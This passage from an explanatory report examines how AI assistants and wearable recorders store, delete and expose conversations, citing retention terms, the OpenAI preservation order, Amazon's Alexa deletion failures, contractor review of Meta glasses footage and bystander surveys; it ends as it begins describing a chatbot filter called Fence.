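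Destroying keys doesn't help if someone copied the text earlier, if Tom repeated the news in another conversation, or if the key itself survives. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk. If the provider has used the text to train a model, removing it from the model requires a separate process called unlearning, which adjusts the model's internal numbers. A stored memory can reverse unlearning. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), five of six models that had been through an unlearning test scored higher on the material to be forgotten when they were connected to a persistent memory.

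### What this means for retention windows

None of these studies gave an assistant a retention window and then tried to recover what had expired. Any conclusion about retention windows is therefore an inference from fairly artificial evidence. The researchers mostly used typed text, invented secrets and small or inexpensive models, and they tested few commercial products and no pendants or watches. A pendant might leave more recoverable information after deletion than a chatbot because it picks up so much small talk, or less because it mishears much of it.

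The results suggest that a window works best if raw and derived records all expire together. The assistant then doesn't have to recognise that a train ticket reveals something about Nadia, because the ticket expires at the same age as everything else. In MemCut, the messages that supported a secret typically spanned 29 days. If eight messages were evenly spaced over that time, a seven-day window would hold about two of them at once, and a 30-day window would hold all eight. Revealing a secret took between two and five messages, so the shorter window would often leave too few messages to reveal it. New remarks can also replace expired records. If Tom mentions Nadia's flat in Lyon every week, the assistant will always have a recent record of it.

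A retention window protects much less if it covers only the raw records. In a test by Chen and colleagues, cleaning only the original messages left the summaries just as revealing as before. An assistant that deletes transcripts after seven days but keeps its summaries for years does the same thing on a schedule. It would delete Tom's exact words but probably still have a record of Nadia's new city.

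It also matters when the clock starts for a derived record. Ohrimenko describes an assistant that could see only the last five messages. The user's message about living in Paris had dropped out of view, but the assistant still knew the city because one of its own later replies had referred to it. Weekly summaries could pass on information in the same way. Suppose Tom mentions Lyon on day 1, the assistant writes its summary on day 7, and the window is seven days:

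| Rule for derived records | When "Lyon" disappears |
|---|---|
| They expire with their oldest source | Day 8 |
| Each has its own seven-day window | Day 14 |
| Each has its own window, and each new summary draws on the last | Possibly never |
| They have no time limit | When Maria deletes them |

The strictest rule would delete the weekly summary one day after the assistant wrote it. To keep summaries useful, a provider would have to choose a longer window, write daily summaries instead, or rewrite each weekly summary as its oldest day expires.

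Backups can keep records past all these dates. If the provider keeps each backup for 30 days, a record with a seven-day window could survive for 37 days. Unless a legal hold forbids it, the provider could avoid this by encrypting each day's records with a separate key and destroying that key when the records expire. The weekly summary would need a key computed from all seven daily keys, so that destroying Monday's key also made every copy of the summary unreadable, including those in backups.

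## Who can obtain stored recordings, and whether deletion promises hold

Even a provider that can find and erase every copy of a recording might not do so. Its terms may let it keep recordings for years, a new owner may change those terms, and a court may forbid it to delete anything. While a recording exists, staff, contractors, thieves and relatives may also see or hear it. Most of these things have already happened with pendants, smart glasses, smart speakers and chatbots.

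### What providers' terms allow

The retention terms below come from Meta's voice notice, Limitless's *Privacy* page, Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple's support page for its newest watches and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). ChatGPT doesn't record continuously, but people tell it things as private as anything Tom says in the café.

| Product | Records | Usual window | Main exception |
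|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI glasses | Voice recordings and transcripts | Up to one year, unless the wearer deletes them sooner | Accidental recordings go within 90 days of detection |
| Limitless pendant | Recordings and transcripts | Until the wearer deletes them or closes the account | The wearer can have audio deleted after a day, week, month or year |
| Siri, ordinary requests | Transcripts, and audio if the user opts in | Up to two years for transcripts | Transcripts that Apple has reviewed may stay longer |
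| Siri Recap | Summaries | Up to seven days, with automatic deletion on | Summaries the wearer saves |
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |

Under Meta's notice, which took effect on 22 July 2025 and was still on its website in June 2026, owners of its older Ray-Ban Stories glasses can switch off the storage of voice recordings. Meta then deletes the sound as soon as it has processed it, and voice control still works. The notice doesn't list this option for the newer AI glasses. Meta therefore doesn't need a year of recordings to carry out commands, and keeps them to improve its products.

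Apple's terms for ordinary Siri requests date from February 2026 and may have changed since. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, from iOS 27, Apple asks users to opt in to AI training on their data.

The periods in the table start at different times. Apple's two years for Siri transcripts run whether or not the user does anything. OpenAI's 30 days begin only when the user deletes a chat, so chats that are never deleted have no time limit.

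Exceptions can also let companies keep conversations far longer than the usual window. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compared the terms of several chatbots in September 2025. Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to ten years if the user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google could keep human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" lasted up to 30 days.

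A provider can also lengthen the retention window. That same month, Anthropic extended its usual period from 30 days to five years for consumers who didn't opt out of having their chats used for training. A pendant company could do the same, and Tom would have no reason to hear about it. If the recordings were only on Maria's phone, the provider would have nothing to keep for longer, though a software update could still start uploading them.

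### A change of owner

Limitless sent recordings from its pendant to the cloud and to outside AI companies for transcription. In *Privacy with Limitless*, Liou pledged that the company would never sell customers' data or look at it without their permission. Meta then bought the company in December 2025.

Siroker told customers in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that Limitless was ending sales of the pendant on 5 December. Existing owners could keep using it for free throughout 2026 only if they accepted a new privacy policy and terms of service. In Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, the service ended that day. Customers there had until 19 December to download their records, after which Limitless would permanently delete their accounts.

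Limitless's new privacy policy, dated the day the pendant went off sale, allows the company to share customers' information within its corporate group, which now includes Meta, to develop products across the group. Liou's notice for bystanders, *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, explains that Limitless may use what the pendant captures to train AI models, including those of its affiliates, and that how long a recording is kept depends mainly on the wearer. It recommends that worried bystanders speak to the person who recorded them.

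Tom may have spoken to Maria when Limitless, a small start-up, held her recordings. One of the world's largest advertising companies now owns Limitless. Maria had to accept the new terms, but nobody had to ask for Tom's agreement. Limitless could argue that it kept its pledge, because selling a company isn't the same as selling its data, but the difference is slight for Tom.

One safeguard in the policy is that, even after a sale, the terms in force when the company collected a piece of information still govern its use. It's unclear how much this protects an old recording once the wearer has accepted new terms for the same account. These documents establish only what Limitless is allowed to do, and no public evidence shows that Meta has trained a model on pendant recordings.

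Setting audio to delete after a day would have left almost no sound in a wearer's account when Meta took over, but the transcripts would have remained. Local storage would have protected users more. Limitless's earlier app, Rewind, kept its screen and microphone recordings on the user's own computer, so a new owner didn't automatically receive them. The new owner still controlled the software, however, and an update switched off all of Rewind's recording from 19 December.

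The sale also exposed a weakness in the case for keeping a long archive, since users can lose it when the provider is sold. A pendant owner in London had two weeks to save years of conversations, and someone who was in hospital or missed the email could have lost everything. People who want a record for life need copies they can open without the provider.

### A court order against deletion

In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If people who used ChatGPT to reproduce articles were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining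 chats would make infringement look rarer than it was.

The order of 13 May required OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". Within days the court refused to reconsider or narrow it (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June (MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025)). The order applied to users of free and paid consumer accounts, small-team accounts and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

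In October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved an agreement between the two sides, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Under it, OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats from 26 September. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of website domains that the news organisations supplied.

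OpenAI said that month that it held data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It also said it was not giving the data to anyone "at this time". The April date probably reflects the 30-day deletion window, because chats that users deleted in mid-April had not yet been erased when the order arrived.

The news organisations did gain access to other conversations. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Removing names from a pendant's transcripts would protect Tom less well, because his job, his operation and his friendship with Maria might all appear together.

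A shorter retention window would have made little difference, just as a small buffer does little against an intruder who stays for months. The window limits what exists when a court acts, but a legal hold then suspends deletion. The order lasted 136 days, so with the 30-day window it covered chats deleted over about 166 days. If OpenAI had erased deleted chats within one day, the order would have covered about 137 days, or roughly a sixth less.

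Never storing the data gave much better protection. Some business customers had a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or its answers, so the order didn't affect them because there was nothing to preserve. But in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a US court ordered a file-sharing website to start saving server data that otherwise existed only briefly in memory. A judge might conceivably order the same of a company that runs a rolling buffer on its servers.

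If Maria's notes are on her phone, a court has to order Maria herself to keep and produce them. It could do that if she and her landlord went to court over the flat. But a single order to a company couldn't stop millions of people from deleting notes on their own phones.

Providers sometimes overstate how well the law protects stored data. On the Limitless help page, Liou told customers that the Fifth Amendment protected them from being forced to produce incriminating documents. That privilege can help Maria if the authorities order her to hand over data, but it's little help if they send the demand to the provider instead, and it doesn't help Tom at all.

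### Alexa's incomplete deletions

Users can rarely tell whether a company has deleted what they asked it to delete. The best evidence comes from a US government case over Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, because investigators could demand the company's internal information. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes their findings.

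Alexa makes an audio file and a transcript of each request. Until mid-2019, when a user pressed "delete recording", Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the user's screen, so the transcript seemed to have been deleted too. Amazon had sold tens of millions of Alexa devices by then.

Amazon also kept some location data from the Alexa app in secondary stores that deletion requests didn't reach. It found the fault in February 2018, recorded it as fixed that October, and learned in April 2019 that it wasn't. It took corrective action in September 2019 but then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. According to the complaint, Amazon never told the affected users.

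By default, Amazon also kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even from accounts unused for years. In September 2019, it began letting users choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but indefinite storage remained the default. The change came two months after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first demanded information from the company.

Much of the case concerned children, because US law forbids online services to keep a child's personal information longer than reasonably necessary. Amazon gave three purposes for keeping children's recordings: answering requests, letting parents review them and improving Alexa. The government replied that answering a request takes only a few seconds, and that the other two purposes didn't justify keeping recordings forever. Companies therefore can't always avoid data minimisation by stating a broad purpose,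 at least when the law protects children and a regulator is willing to sue.

Amazon agreed in a settlement to pay $25 million, delete children's profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent objects, and honour deletion requests, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The FTC added that Amazon could no longer build or improve products with data that people had asked it to delete. Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. The settlement meant those claims were never tested at trial.

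The $25 million penalty was small for Amazon, equal to about 35 minutes of revenue at the annual rate of more than $380 billion given in the complaint. It came four years after Amazon had stopped keeping transcripts of deleted recordings. Regulators can establish what happened and force a company to change, but they may act long after someone has read the transcript.

A three-month window that applied only to audio would have left the transcripts in place. A window that covered every store would have removed them if it had worked, but the location failures show that a company can believe it has deleted data when it hasn't. With local storage, Amazon would have had no secondary stores to overlook. Discarding both sound and text after each answer would also have solved the problem, but some parents would have lost a history they wanted, and Amazon would have lost training data.

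### People who watch and listen

Automated systems process most recordings, but companies also pay people to check the results. Meta's glasses are the best-documented recent case. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published interviews with employees of Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. The employees labeled footage from the glasses to train Meta's AI.

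Fortune (2026) reported in March that a worker reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage had told newspapers, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." Workers described people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* reports that they also saw bank details and that contractors reviewed sound as well as pictures. One worker doubted that the people in the videos knew they were being recorded. Meta replied that humans may review people's interactions with its AI but did not directly address how such footage had reached the workers (Kanchwala, 2026).

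Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months of the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cites the BBC. Human review may have continued, since Meta can give the same work to another company.

By September, more than 70 people had sued Meta, claiming that workers had seen their intimate images, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). Clarkson, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that an amended complaint also covered bystanders who find themselves "being recorded by users of these glasses". In a separate case, a wearer alleges that the glasses recorded several conversations without the trigger words (Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

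The workers' accounts are strong evidence that contractors saw intimate footage. Several people described it independently of the lawsuits, and Meta acknowledged that humans review some material. The accounts don't establish how many clips were intimate or how the clips they reviewed were chosen from everything the glasses recorded.

According to Meta's notice, the people who review voice recordings work in monitored systems and can access only what a task requires. Altering the pitch of a recording makes the speaker harder to recognise, but it doesn't change the words or hide what a video shows, such as a bathroom.

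Reviewers also make the product better. Meta says they catch requests that software is likely to misinterpret and help it understand regional dialects. A wearer with an unusual accent may get a worse assistant if nobody checks its mistakes. Asking the wearer to opt in is a reasonable compromise for the wearer's own requests, but it doesn't work for Tom, because Maria can't consent for him by changing a setting on her account.

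A shorter window would have prevented this review only if Meta had deleted the footage before a worker opened it. Companies often exempt reviewed material from their usual retention periods, as Apple does with Siri transcripts and Google did with Gemini chats. Processing the footage on the glasses or the phone would have kept it from Sama, unless the wearer shared it for training. Not filming would also have protected the wearer from anyone else who later opened the phone.

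Internal access can be just as broad. According to the US Department of Justice's complaint, 30,000 Amazon employees could listen to Alexa users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and about half of them had no business reason to. Many didn't work on products that used Alexa. The complaint doesn't state how many of them listened.

### Thieves and shared computers

Thieves often reach stored data by signing in as the owner. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details on dark-web markets. A stranger with one of these might be able to read a person's whole chat history without breaking into OpenAI. The FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of security so poor that hackers took control of customers' accounts, cameras and videos. It also alleged that any Ring employee or contractor could watch customers' private videos.

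Careless sharing can expose stored conversations even when no one steals them. Mireshghallah and Li also list more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, that were exposed through public links.

Records kept only on the owner's device can't be stolen in a break-in at the provider, but the device then has to protect them. Microsoft Recall, announced in May 2024 for a new class of Windows PCs, is a clear example of how that protection can fail. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search for anything they have seen. Microsoft stressed that the pictures never left the computer.

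Before Recall's release, security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, examined the test version and found that it stored the extracted text in an ordinary database that other software running under the user's account could read. Disk encryption protected the data if a laptop was stolen while switched off, but not once the owner had signed in. Malicious software, or a partner using the unlocked computer, could then have copied months of emails, messages and web pages in moments, already sorted for searching.

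Microsoft postponed the launch and redesigned the product. Recall is now off until the user turns it on. It encrypts the pictures and the database, processes them in a protected area of memory, and requires a face scan, fingerprint or PIN before opening them. It is also designed to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft released this version to the public in April 2025.

The redesign makes it much harder for ordinary malware to copy the database. It protects less against someone in the household, because Recall accepts a PIN if the face or fingerprint reader isn't available, and many couples know each other's PINs.

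Recall's storage works like a very large rolling buffer. When it fills its allotted space, Recall deletes the oldest pictures. The allotment depends on the size of the disk and is 25 GB by default on a PC with 256 GB of storage, which Microsoft estimated would hold about three months of pictures. Users can also set a time limit of between 30 and 180 days for keeping pictures, pause recording, or exclude particular apps and websites.

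A shorter retention window would considerably reduce the risk from theft and shared devices. A partner who opened Recall once would find 30 days of Maria's screenshots instead of 90. With a one-day limit, which Microsoft doesn't offer, they would see only what she had done since yesterday. Local storage is a disadvantage here because the person most likely to look is already in the house. If Recall had never saved the screenshots, a partner could still open Maria's email, but they couldn't see a message she had read and deleted.

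Tom's messages are in those pictures too. Even if he sets his messages to Maria to disappear after an hour, a copy stays on her computer for months if she has one open when Recall saves the screen. In response, the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, made its Windows version block screenshots by default in May 2025, but Tom can't rely on every app to do this.

### How often it happens

All of these cases became public because someone sued, investigated or talked to a journalist. They show that each kind of exposure is possible, but not how common it is. Similar incidents may have stayed secret, and most recordings may sit on a server for years without anyone opening them. The public figures mostly measure possible exposure. For example, Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to recordings, but thousands of them may have listened or almost none.

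The harm also differed greatly between the cases. The order against OpenAI affected the deleted chats of nearly all its consumer users, but the saved copies went into a locked system. At Sama, strangers watched footage of people undressing, though far fewer people may have been affected.

The longer a provider keeps a recording, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose a provider has a 2% chance each year of an incident that exposes everything it holds. This figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher or lower. A recording kept for a week then has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of exposure. The chance rises to 1 in 50 if the recording is kept for a year, and to about 18% over ten years. A short retention window therefore reduces the risk from breaches and changes of owner, as long as deletion works and no court suspends it. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to human review,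 which may happen within days of a recording.

Providers could replace the invented figure with real ones by publishing how many recordings their staff and contractors opened, how many legal demands they received, how many accounts intruders entered and how many deletion requests failed. Amazon's own checks found failed deletions of location data seven times in four years, so companies can collect at least some of these numbers.

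## Whether short retention protects the people nearby

Whether a short retention window protects Tom depends on what he objects to. It directly addresses only the objection that Maria still has his words next month. He might instead mind that a device captured them at all, that software can identify him, or that she passes them on.

### Questions straight after a conversation

The most direct evidence on how people in Tom's position feel about storage comes from the Georgia Tech team behind the Personal Audio Loop, the rolling buffer on a phone. People often take a principled stand on privacy in surveys and then act differently. Iachello, Truong and colleagues (2006), in *Prototyping and Sampling Experience to Evaluate Ubiquitous Computing Privacy*, therefore wanted reactions to a conversation that had just taken place. They called their method a "paratype":

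1. Three researchers and graduate students, whom the team called proxies, went about their normal lives.
2. After a conversation of more than three or four sentences, the proxy gave the other person a card describing the Personal Audio Loop.
3. That person imagined that the proxy had been using the device during the conversation, and filled in an anonymous questionnaire about it.

The device wasn't running, partly because the team had ethical objections to recording people this way. The proxies approached strangers as well as acquaintances, handed out 45 questionnaires and got 41 usable ones back. The respondents included teachers, hairdressers and lawyers, but 24 of them worked in IT or research. They answered on a scale from 1 (not important or not likely) to 5 (very important or very likely):

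| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| How important is it that the user tells you about the device? | 3.8 |
| How important is it that the user asks permission to use it? | 3.8 |
| How important is it that the user asks before copying the sound? | 4.0 |
| How important is it that the user asks before replaying it to others? | 4.3 |
| How likely is it that you would ask the user to erase it? | 2.3 |

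Forty-three percent of people would have let the user keep the conversation for as long as he or she needed it, and another 22% for up to a week. The designers had expected people to want a window of 10 minutes to an hour. Only seven of the 41 thought they would be likely to ask for deletion.

People who considered the conversation confidential were much more likely to want it erased (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their wish to control copying and replaying was less closely linked to confidentiality (0.40 and 0.36). Tom might therefore let Maria keep a recording of his holiday story for months, yet object if she played ten seconds of it to her flatmate, which a 15-minute buffer gives her enough time to do.

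Iachello and colleagues concluded that standard data-protection guidelines are poorly suited to such devices. The proxies had marked a conversation as sensitive if it touched on subjects that data-protection law singles out, such as money, health or religion. These marks did not correlate significantly with how confidential the other person thought the conversation was. For example, a remark about a mutual friend's marriage may not fit any of the legal categories but could still end a friendship.

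The guidelines also assume a large organisation with a database. Formal consent procedures and ways to seek redress are too burdensome for one person's recordings of their own conversations. A storage limit restricts how long a recording is kept, whereas the respondents worried about misuse. The researchers recommended that designers focus more on what people do with a recording and how it affects their relationships.

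These answers are weaker evidence for a long archive than they seem. "As long as needed" still ties storage to a purpose, and the researchers suggested that people can't choose a sensible time limit without knowing how the risk of misuse grows. One proxy avoided handing out questionnaires in awkward situations such as a medical visit, where confidentiality matters most. Even in a random sample of 41 people, the 43% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

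The technology has changed too. In 2006 the sound stayed on one person's phone, and nobody could search it by typing "operation". The questionnaire had no questions about company servers, transcripts or AI models trained on what people said. Tom might let a friend record him under the 2006 conditions but not under these.

The team's trial of the working device offers more support for a short window. Users reported that the people they talked to often didn't object once they understood that the device kept sound only briefly and couldn't store it permanently. But someone has to explain this to them, and some users avoided mentioning the device because they were tired of explaining it.

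### What wearers are willing to offer

Cameras add faces and surroundings to the recording. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 people in China as bystanders and 232 as wearers of camera glasses. Each person considered six scenes, from a street with travel companions to a gym full of strangers. On seven-point scales, bystanders rated what they would want to know and what protection they would expect, and wearers rated what they would be willing to provide.

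Bystanders were more worried than wearers (5.07 against 4.59). On average, wearers considered recording more reasonable than unreasonable in every scene, even the gym. Across the six scenes, the two groups differed significantly on only two of the ten items, which were whether the wearer would share the recording and whether they would get consent first. Some of the widest gaps were in the gym scene, at 1.04 points on sharing and 0.81 on consent.

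The survey also asked about automatic deletion and about telling people how long the recording would last. Wearers and bystanders did not differ significantly overall on either. Bystanders may still care about retention, since the gap measures only how much the two groups disagree. But the result suggests that wearers may be nearly as willing to delete recordings as bystanders want them to be. A short window may therefore be one of the easier protections to agree on, because it doesn't stop the wearer from recording.

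In each scene, 31 to 39% of bystanders expected to ask for deletion if they noticed the recording, and 52 to 80% expected to try to avoid the camera. In the Personal Audio Loop study, about 17% thought they would be likely to ask for deletion. The questions and countries differ too much for a close comparison, but video of a stranger in a gym probably bothers people more than sound from a friendly chat.

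The survey is limited because its scenes were imaginary, its participants were mostly young and well educated, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses. Recruiters found the wearers in enthusiasts' groups, so the gaps may partly reflect the kind of person who wants such glasses.

*Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 761 Americans to imagine being either the owner of a smart-home device or a bystander, such as a guest or cleaner. Judgments in the two roles didn't differ significantly. Who would receive the data, and for what purpose, mattered most. Participants also accepted the sharing of activity logs more readily than that of audio or video. This gives some support to discarding the audio, although a log that someone unlocked a door is far less personal than a summary of a conversation.

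Frik and colleagues varied seven features of their scenarios, but not the retention period. Wang and colleagues asked about retention but didn't compare different periods. An experiment could describe the same pendant to several groups, changing only how long it kept summaries (a minute, a week or a year). Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how many people would change their minds about a device because of a shorter retention period.

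Two other results suggest that some objections would remain even if the retention period were very short. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a forum of 319 Americans that Meta organised with the lab. Participants considered glasses that would always process their surroundings and automatically choose when to capture something. Opposition rose from 55% before the discussions to 73% afterwards, when 16% were in favour. Some thought such glasses would disrespect people who might not want to be recorded. But the participants answered as possible wearers, and many also worried about their own data or wanted to control the glasses themselves.

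The speech-coaching device in *WSCoach* (2025) has almost no retention window, since it keeps little more than a count of unwanted words. Some people who tried it still saw its constant listening as surveillance. These wearers had chosen to take part, so a bystander who knew less about the device would have at least as much reason to feel uneasy.

### What one watch picked up

Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, wore an Apple Watch over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026 with Siri Recap set to run all day. He later wore it to a café, where he talked to a barista who didn't know the feature was on. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared, which mentioned how the barista had bought a video game cheaply.

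Cox then sat in a corner and typed. The watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. At home, its summaries had covered a therapy session that his partner was having and some of a phone conversation she had in a different room.

Apple says the feature uses the length and clarity of speech to favour the wearer's own conversations over those of people passing by. However, on the same support page, Apple says the feature summarises whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer, such as a lecture in a quiet room. Cox wasn't speaking while he typed, so the barista's voice may have been the clearest within range. If so, the watch worked as Apple designed it to, and the design protects strangers best when the wearer is talking.

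One reporter's trial shows that Siri Recap can summarise people who aren't talking to the wearer, but not how often this happens. Cox deliberately chose the setting that captures the most, and Apple could improve the software before releasing it. A wearer who switched the feature on only at work wouldn't have captured a therapy session at home, though the watch might still have picked up colleagues' private calls. Testers could measure how often this happens by playing conversations at set distances, with the wearer talking in half of the trials and silent in the rest, and counting how many end up in a summary.

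Automatic deletion after seven days would have made little difference to Cox's partner, who read the summary of the therapy session on the watch after that weekend. It would do more for the café customers, who didn't know the summary existed and so couldn't ask Cox to remove it.

### Lights, chimes and silence

Bystanders can object to a recording only if they know about it. Current products give them very different signals:

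| Device or feature | Signal to people nearby | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's camera glasses | A small light | While the camera records |
| Live Rewind | A chime and an animation on the watch | After the 15 seconds of speech it displays |
| Siri Recap | None that Apple lists | Only the wearer gets a notice when a scheduled session starts or stops |

The best measurement of whether people notice a recording light comes from a study of laptop webcams. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues asked 98 people to read, write, play a game or watch a video on a computer, and secretly switched on its webcam for ten seconds, which lit a blue light next to the lens. Afterwards, 28% mentioned the light or the camera without prompting, and 45% reported the light when they saw it in a list of possible events.

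The participants then filled in a form on paper in front of the same laptop, and the webcam came on again. Nobody mentioned the light without prompting, and only 5% picked it from the list. Even among the 44 people who reported the light during the computer task, 20 didn't report that the camera had recorded them. When the researchers added a symbol that filled the screen, 93% noticed it during computer tasks and 59% during paper tasks.

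Tom is more likely to notice the light on smart glasses than these figures suggest, because people look at each other's faces when they talk. The couple at the next table are more like the participants doing paperwork, since the light is nearby but their attention is elsewhere. They are also farther from the light than someone sitting at a laptop.

In *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos, users of Ray-Ban Meta glasses found the recording light hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. Many bystanders didn't know what it meant, partly because it didn't look like the familiar blinking red light of a video camera. One user reported that the glasses still recorded with the light covered. Another liked the glasses for being "sneaky", because his fiancée didn't notice when he photographed her.

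In the Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought that such lights gave enough protection. Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders, chosen by 72%, and 59% of wearers chose it too. Sound was less popular in the team's in-depth interviews with 20 researchers and experienced users. One user thought a loud voice during a photograph would be awkward. Another questioned the value of any signal: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

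Live Rewind's chime can alert Tom even if he is looking at the menu, but he has to hear it over the noise of the café and recognise what it means. Apple gives no figures on how many people hear and recognise it. If Tom recognises the chime, he can ask Maria not to save the text, though she may already have read it.

A chime suits a feature that the wearer uses briefly, but Siri Recap can run for 16 hours, with no single moment to announce. A chime with each new summary would sound minutes after people had spoken, and people would soon stop noticing a light that stayed on all day.

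Wearers could tell people they are recording, but few always do. In a survey of 103 smart glasses owners for Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, only 4% said they always told others when they were recording. Another Security.org survey, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), found that 72% of Americans worried about secret recording by wearable cameras, and only 20% were very confident they could recognise camera glasses.

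Recording devices could become even harder to recognise. In *VueBuds*, Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues (2026) fitted tiny cameras to ordinary Sony wireless earbuds. They rated the earbuds low, and below smart glasses, on how clearly they signal recording to others. Companies ship more than 340 million pairs of earbuds a year, compared with about two million smart glasses, so bystanders couldn't reasonably treat every pair of earbuds as a possible camera.

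### Which objections a short window meets

Poor signals strengthen the case for short retention in one respect. Consent, refusal and requests for deletion all require bystanders to know about the recording. Automatic deletion protects them even if they never find out, as long as it works and the wearer hasn't saved or copied the record first. How far it helps depends on the objection:

| What the bystander minds | A 15-second buffer | Summaries deleted after seven days |
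|---|---|---|
| The device captures their words | Objection remains | Objection remains |
| The wearer keeps the words | Met, unless the wearer saves them | Met after a week, unless the wearer saves them |
| Software identifies them | Remains if it does so immediately | Remains while a summary contains a name or other clues |
| Other people learn what they said | Mostly met, because little speech is available | Remains for a week, and longer for exported copies |

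Short retention most helps people the user sees often, because it limits how much the assistant can accumulate about them. Suppose Maria's assistant summarizes her conversations with Tom, whom she sees twice a week. If it deletes each summary after seven days, her account holds about two at any time. Without deletion, it would hold 104 after a year, and together they could reveal much more about his health, work and friends. A stranger who passes Maria once benefits less, because there is only one summary to delete.

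Identification can happen too quickly for a limit on retention to help. Smart glasses could photograph a stranger, match the face to a name and delete the picture within a second, and the wearer would still know the name. Blurring faces before anyone can see them addresses this more directly. Gao and colleagues describe SITARA, a system that blurs and encrypts faces and restores them only with consent, though this takes extra processing time and energy.

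Time limits also apply to each wearer separately, while a bystander may meet many wearers. Suppose a café is open every day, and 20 different customers a day wear watches that summarise what a barista says. With seven-day deletion, about 140 summaries of the barista's conversations exist at any moment, spread across the customers' accounts, compared with 7,300 after a year without deletion. But new summaries replace old ones as fast as they expire, so the barista can never assume that the past week's conversations have left no record.

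## Whether to limit storage by age or by content

A retention window deletes remarks by age, regardless of their content. Suppose Maria mentions in the café that she is allergic to penicillin, and later in the same conversation she and Tom quarrel about money. Maria would probably want her assistant to remember the allergy permanently and delete the quarrel within days. No single retention window can do this, because the assistant would delete both at about the same time, whether the window is seven days or a year.

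The alternative is to limit storage by content. The assistant would keep a few kinds of information for years, keep others briefly and never store some at all. Someone then has to choose the kinds, and the software has to tell them apart.

### What people want an assistant to forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 American adults to recall something they had told a chatbot and later wished it would forget. The participants described 179 incidents. The researchers sorted these by the kind of information involved and arrived at 15 categories:

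| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Identity and official matters | Identifying details; finances; legal and administrative proceedings; career-sensitive information |
| Body | Health; intimate and sexual information |
| Relationships | Romantic relationships; family and close relations; tensions with friends, colleagues and others |
| Feelings and experiences | Emotional vulnerability; negative self-image; traumatic events; stigmatised or taboo activities |
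| Background and beliefs | Culture and ethnicity; religion, politics and other beliefs |

The researchers did not group the categories in their list, so the areas on the left are only a guide. The last 50 participants added no new category, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for similar people. But the survey included only people who had already wanted a chatbot to forget something, so it can't show how common that wish is.

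Several of the categories, such as emotional vulnerability and trouble with a friend, get no special protection under the GDPR. A category can also be too broad. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

Telling people to say less wouldn't solve the problem. Many participants had shared the information because they needed help, for example with a relationship or a question about sexual health. Others had typed it while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

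### How Fence filters a conversation

Xu and colleagues turned the categories into a filter for chatbots called Fence. It works in four steps:

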